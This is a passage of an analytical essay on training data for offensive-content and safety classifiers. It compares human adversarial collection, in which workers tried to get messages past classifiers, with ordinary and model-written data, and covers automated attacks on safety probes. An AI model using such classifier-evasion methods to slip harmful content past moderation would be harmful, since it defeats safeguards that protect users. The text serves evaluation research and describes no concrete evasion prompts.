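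The tasks also differ in ways that probably favour adversarial data in the later study. People can usually settle whether a statement follows from a passage more easily than whether a remark is offensive, and several people checked every label. Workers also wrote both true and false statements, so a model couldn't do better by giving one answer more often. In 2019, workers tried only to get offensive messages past the classifier, so another 17 rounds could have kept adding false alarms.

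The 26% gain applied only to new statements about the same ten passages. On two existing language-inference tests, models trained on each of the three datasets scored about the same as one another and as the model before this training. Posts on a public forum constantly cover subjects that are missing from the training data, so this null result may be more relevant to a classifier used there than the 26% gain.

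### Does the data fit one model too closely?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using adversarial collection to make tests. Suppose a classifier recognises plain insults but misses metaphorical ones. A test made from its failures will consist mostly of metaphorical insults, so a new classifier that misses plain insults could still do well on it. They call such collection "mode-seeking" rather than "mass covering", meaning that it concentrates examples in a few difficult areas instead of spreading them over the whole task. Because the test contains only the old model's mistakes, a new model can also score better by making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

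Adversarial training data could become lopsided in the same way, as the question-answering study shows. Out of 1,130 validation questions of each type, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample from workers attacking BERT and 50 among the questions that fooled it. BERT was presumably good at finding dates, so workers asked about them less often, and discarding the questions that failed to fool it then cut their share by about half. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) similarly predicts that workers will "ultimately converge on reasoning types that are especially difficult for particular model adversaries".

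Retraining is one possible remedy, because it changes which kinds of example are difficult for the model. In the study by Nie and colleagues, 38% of the first round's examples involved numbers. By the third round, after the models had trained on the earlier data, the figure was 10% according to the paper's table and 17% according to its text. The new kinds of passage in that round may account for some of the drop.

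Wallace and colleagues measured variety directly by comparing each statement with the most similar one in the same dataset, using a score that is higher when the wording is closer. The average was 41.2 for ordinary data, 41.9 for data written against an unchanged model and 39.5 for data written against an updated one. The data became slightly more repetitive when writers attacked a fixed model, as Bowman and Dahl would expect, but more varied when the model kept improving.

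They also tested whether the data helped a different model, ALBERT, which no worker had attacked. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data and to 85.8% with the updated-model data. ALBERT therefore made 16% fewer errors with the updated-model data than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. Some of the benefit may have been specific to RoBERTa. Most of it seems to have carried over, but the test is too small to show how much.

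Nie and colleagues found that workers also fooled the rotating copies of RoBERTa, and took this as a sign that models of that class share weaknesses. Their results support this, but also show that it matters which class was attacked. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the first round, in which workers had attacked BERT. On the two rounds in which workers had attacked RoBERTa, its lead was less than one point, even though it was five points better on an ordinary test. A3 was probably at the same disadvantage, because it had the same design as the classifiers that workers had attacked.

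Nie and colleagues replaced some ordinary training data with adversarial data while keeping the total amount fixed. If adversarial data taught a model mainly about quirks, this swap should have lowered accuracy on ordinary tests. In two versions of the swap, accuracy on those tests changed by half a point or less, while accuracy on the adversarial rounds rose by 9 to 28 points. The researchers conclude that adversarial data is more efficient, but the model still had a great many ordinary examples, and a few more would have taught it little. The result shows that adversarial data can be added to a large ordinary dataset without harm, but it gives little guidance to someone starting with 3,000 messages.

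### What recent safety classifiers learn from

Developers can now have language models write the examples instead. According to *Aegis2.0* (2025), GPT-4 generated 85% of the training portion of WildGuardMix, a dataset for moderating what people and chatbots say to each other.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a three-way comparison of training data for hate speech detection. Eight language models wrote text in the voices of many invented characters, and six automatic judges labelled it. The paper then compares detectors on four tests, and the table gives F1 for three of them, all based on RoBERTa. The first was trained on the four adversarial rounds by Vidgen and colleagues, the second on 13 ordinary datasets, and the third on the model-written data.

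| Test | Human adversarial data | Ordinary data | Model-written data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab) | 72.4 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| Davidson (tweets) | 82.3 | 90.8 | 74.7 |
| MHS (comments from three platforms) | 66.7 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| HateBenchSet (written by language models) | 79.4 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| Average | 75.2 | 78.5 | 74.6 |

The detector trained on ordinary data has the highest average, but the comparison between the three sources isn't fair. The datasets differ in size, and most of the ordinary detector's lead over the adversarial one comes from the Davidson tweets, which may have been among the 13 datasets used to train the ordinary detector. The detector trained on model-written data did best by a clear margin on the test that language models also wrote.

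That last pattern also affects the main claim for the model-written data. Further training on this data raised the adversarially trained detector's average from 75.2 to 77.3, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence that the model-written data adds something the human data lacked. But the whole gain came from HateBenchSet. On the three tests written by people, the detector's average stayed at 73.8, while the average for the detector trained on ordinary data fell from 77.1 to 76.3.

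Variety made a clearer difference. Zhang and colleagues raised average F1 by 3.9 points by using eight language models instead of one, while keeping the training set at 10,000 examples and the number of target groups at five. Lack of variety may also explain some failures of model-written text. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) found that training on such text gave results up to 30% worse than training on human text, because the language models kept using the same few insults. The systems in that study rewrote toxic text politely instead of detecting it, so the loss for a classifier could be smaller. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025), however, reports that adding balanced synthetic posts to existing data helped models handle unfamiliar expressions without making them worse on familiar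 ones.

Language models can also replace the workers as attackers. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes training one model to write difficult examples, then fine-tuning a safety classifier on them. Its main claim is that small classifiers can match or beat larger ones, which doesn't establish whether the difficult examples were better than the same number of easy ones.

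*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared automatic attacks with ordinary model-written examples. Its classifiers were probes, small programs that take a language model's internal activity as input instead of the text itself. A probe for harmful replies started with 50 examples and an AUC of 0.876. One round of attacks lowered the AUC to 0.84, and ten rounds brought it to 0.888 in one version of the procedure and 0.878 in the other. Probes trained on data from ordinary prompting alone reached about 0.91.

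Attacks helped much more with a probe that judged whether a reply followed the user's instructions, raising its AUC from 0.742 to as much as 0.867, but even there the best ordinary dataset did at least as well. Checkervarty's other experiments suggest why the two probes differed. Training on one kind of harmful reply gave the probe most of what it needed to recognise the others, while training on one way of ignoring an instruction helped much less with the rest. If this holds for text classifiers, attacks should be most useful when they produce kinds of offence missing from the ordinary data. Backhanded compliments could be one of these, since training on slurs probably doesn't help a classifier much in spotting them. But a developer who already knows about backhanded compliments could just ask people to write some.

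Ordinary data has also become much cheaper to label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human labels with labels from language models on a collection of 278,000 German political comments from TikTok. Classifiers trained on large numbers of model-labelled comments beat those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost, although this depended on splitting the labelling task into two questions. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore label far more ordinary examples than in 2019, so comparing equal numbers of messages, as Dinan and colleagues did, now overstates the value of adversarial ones.
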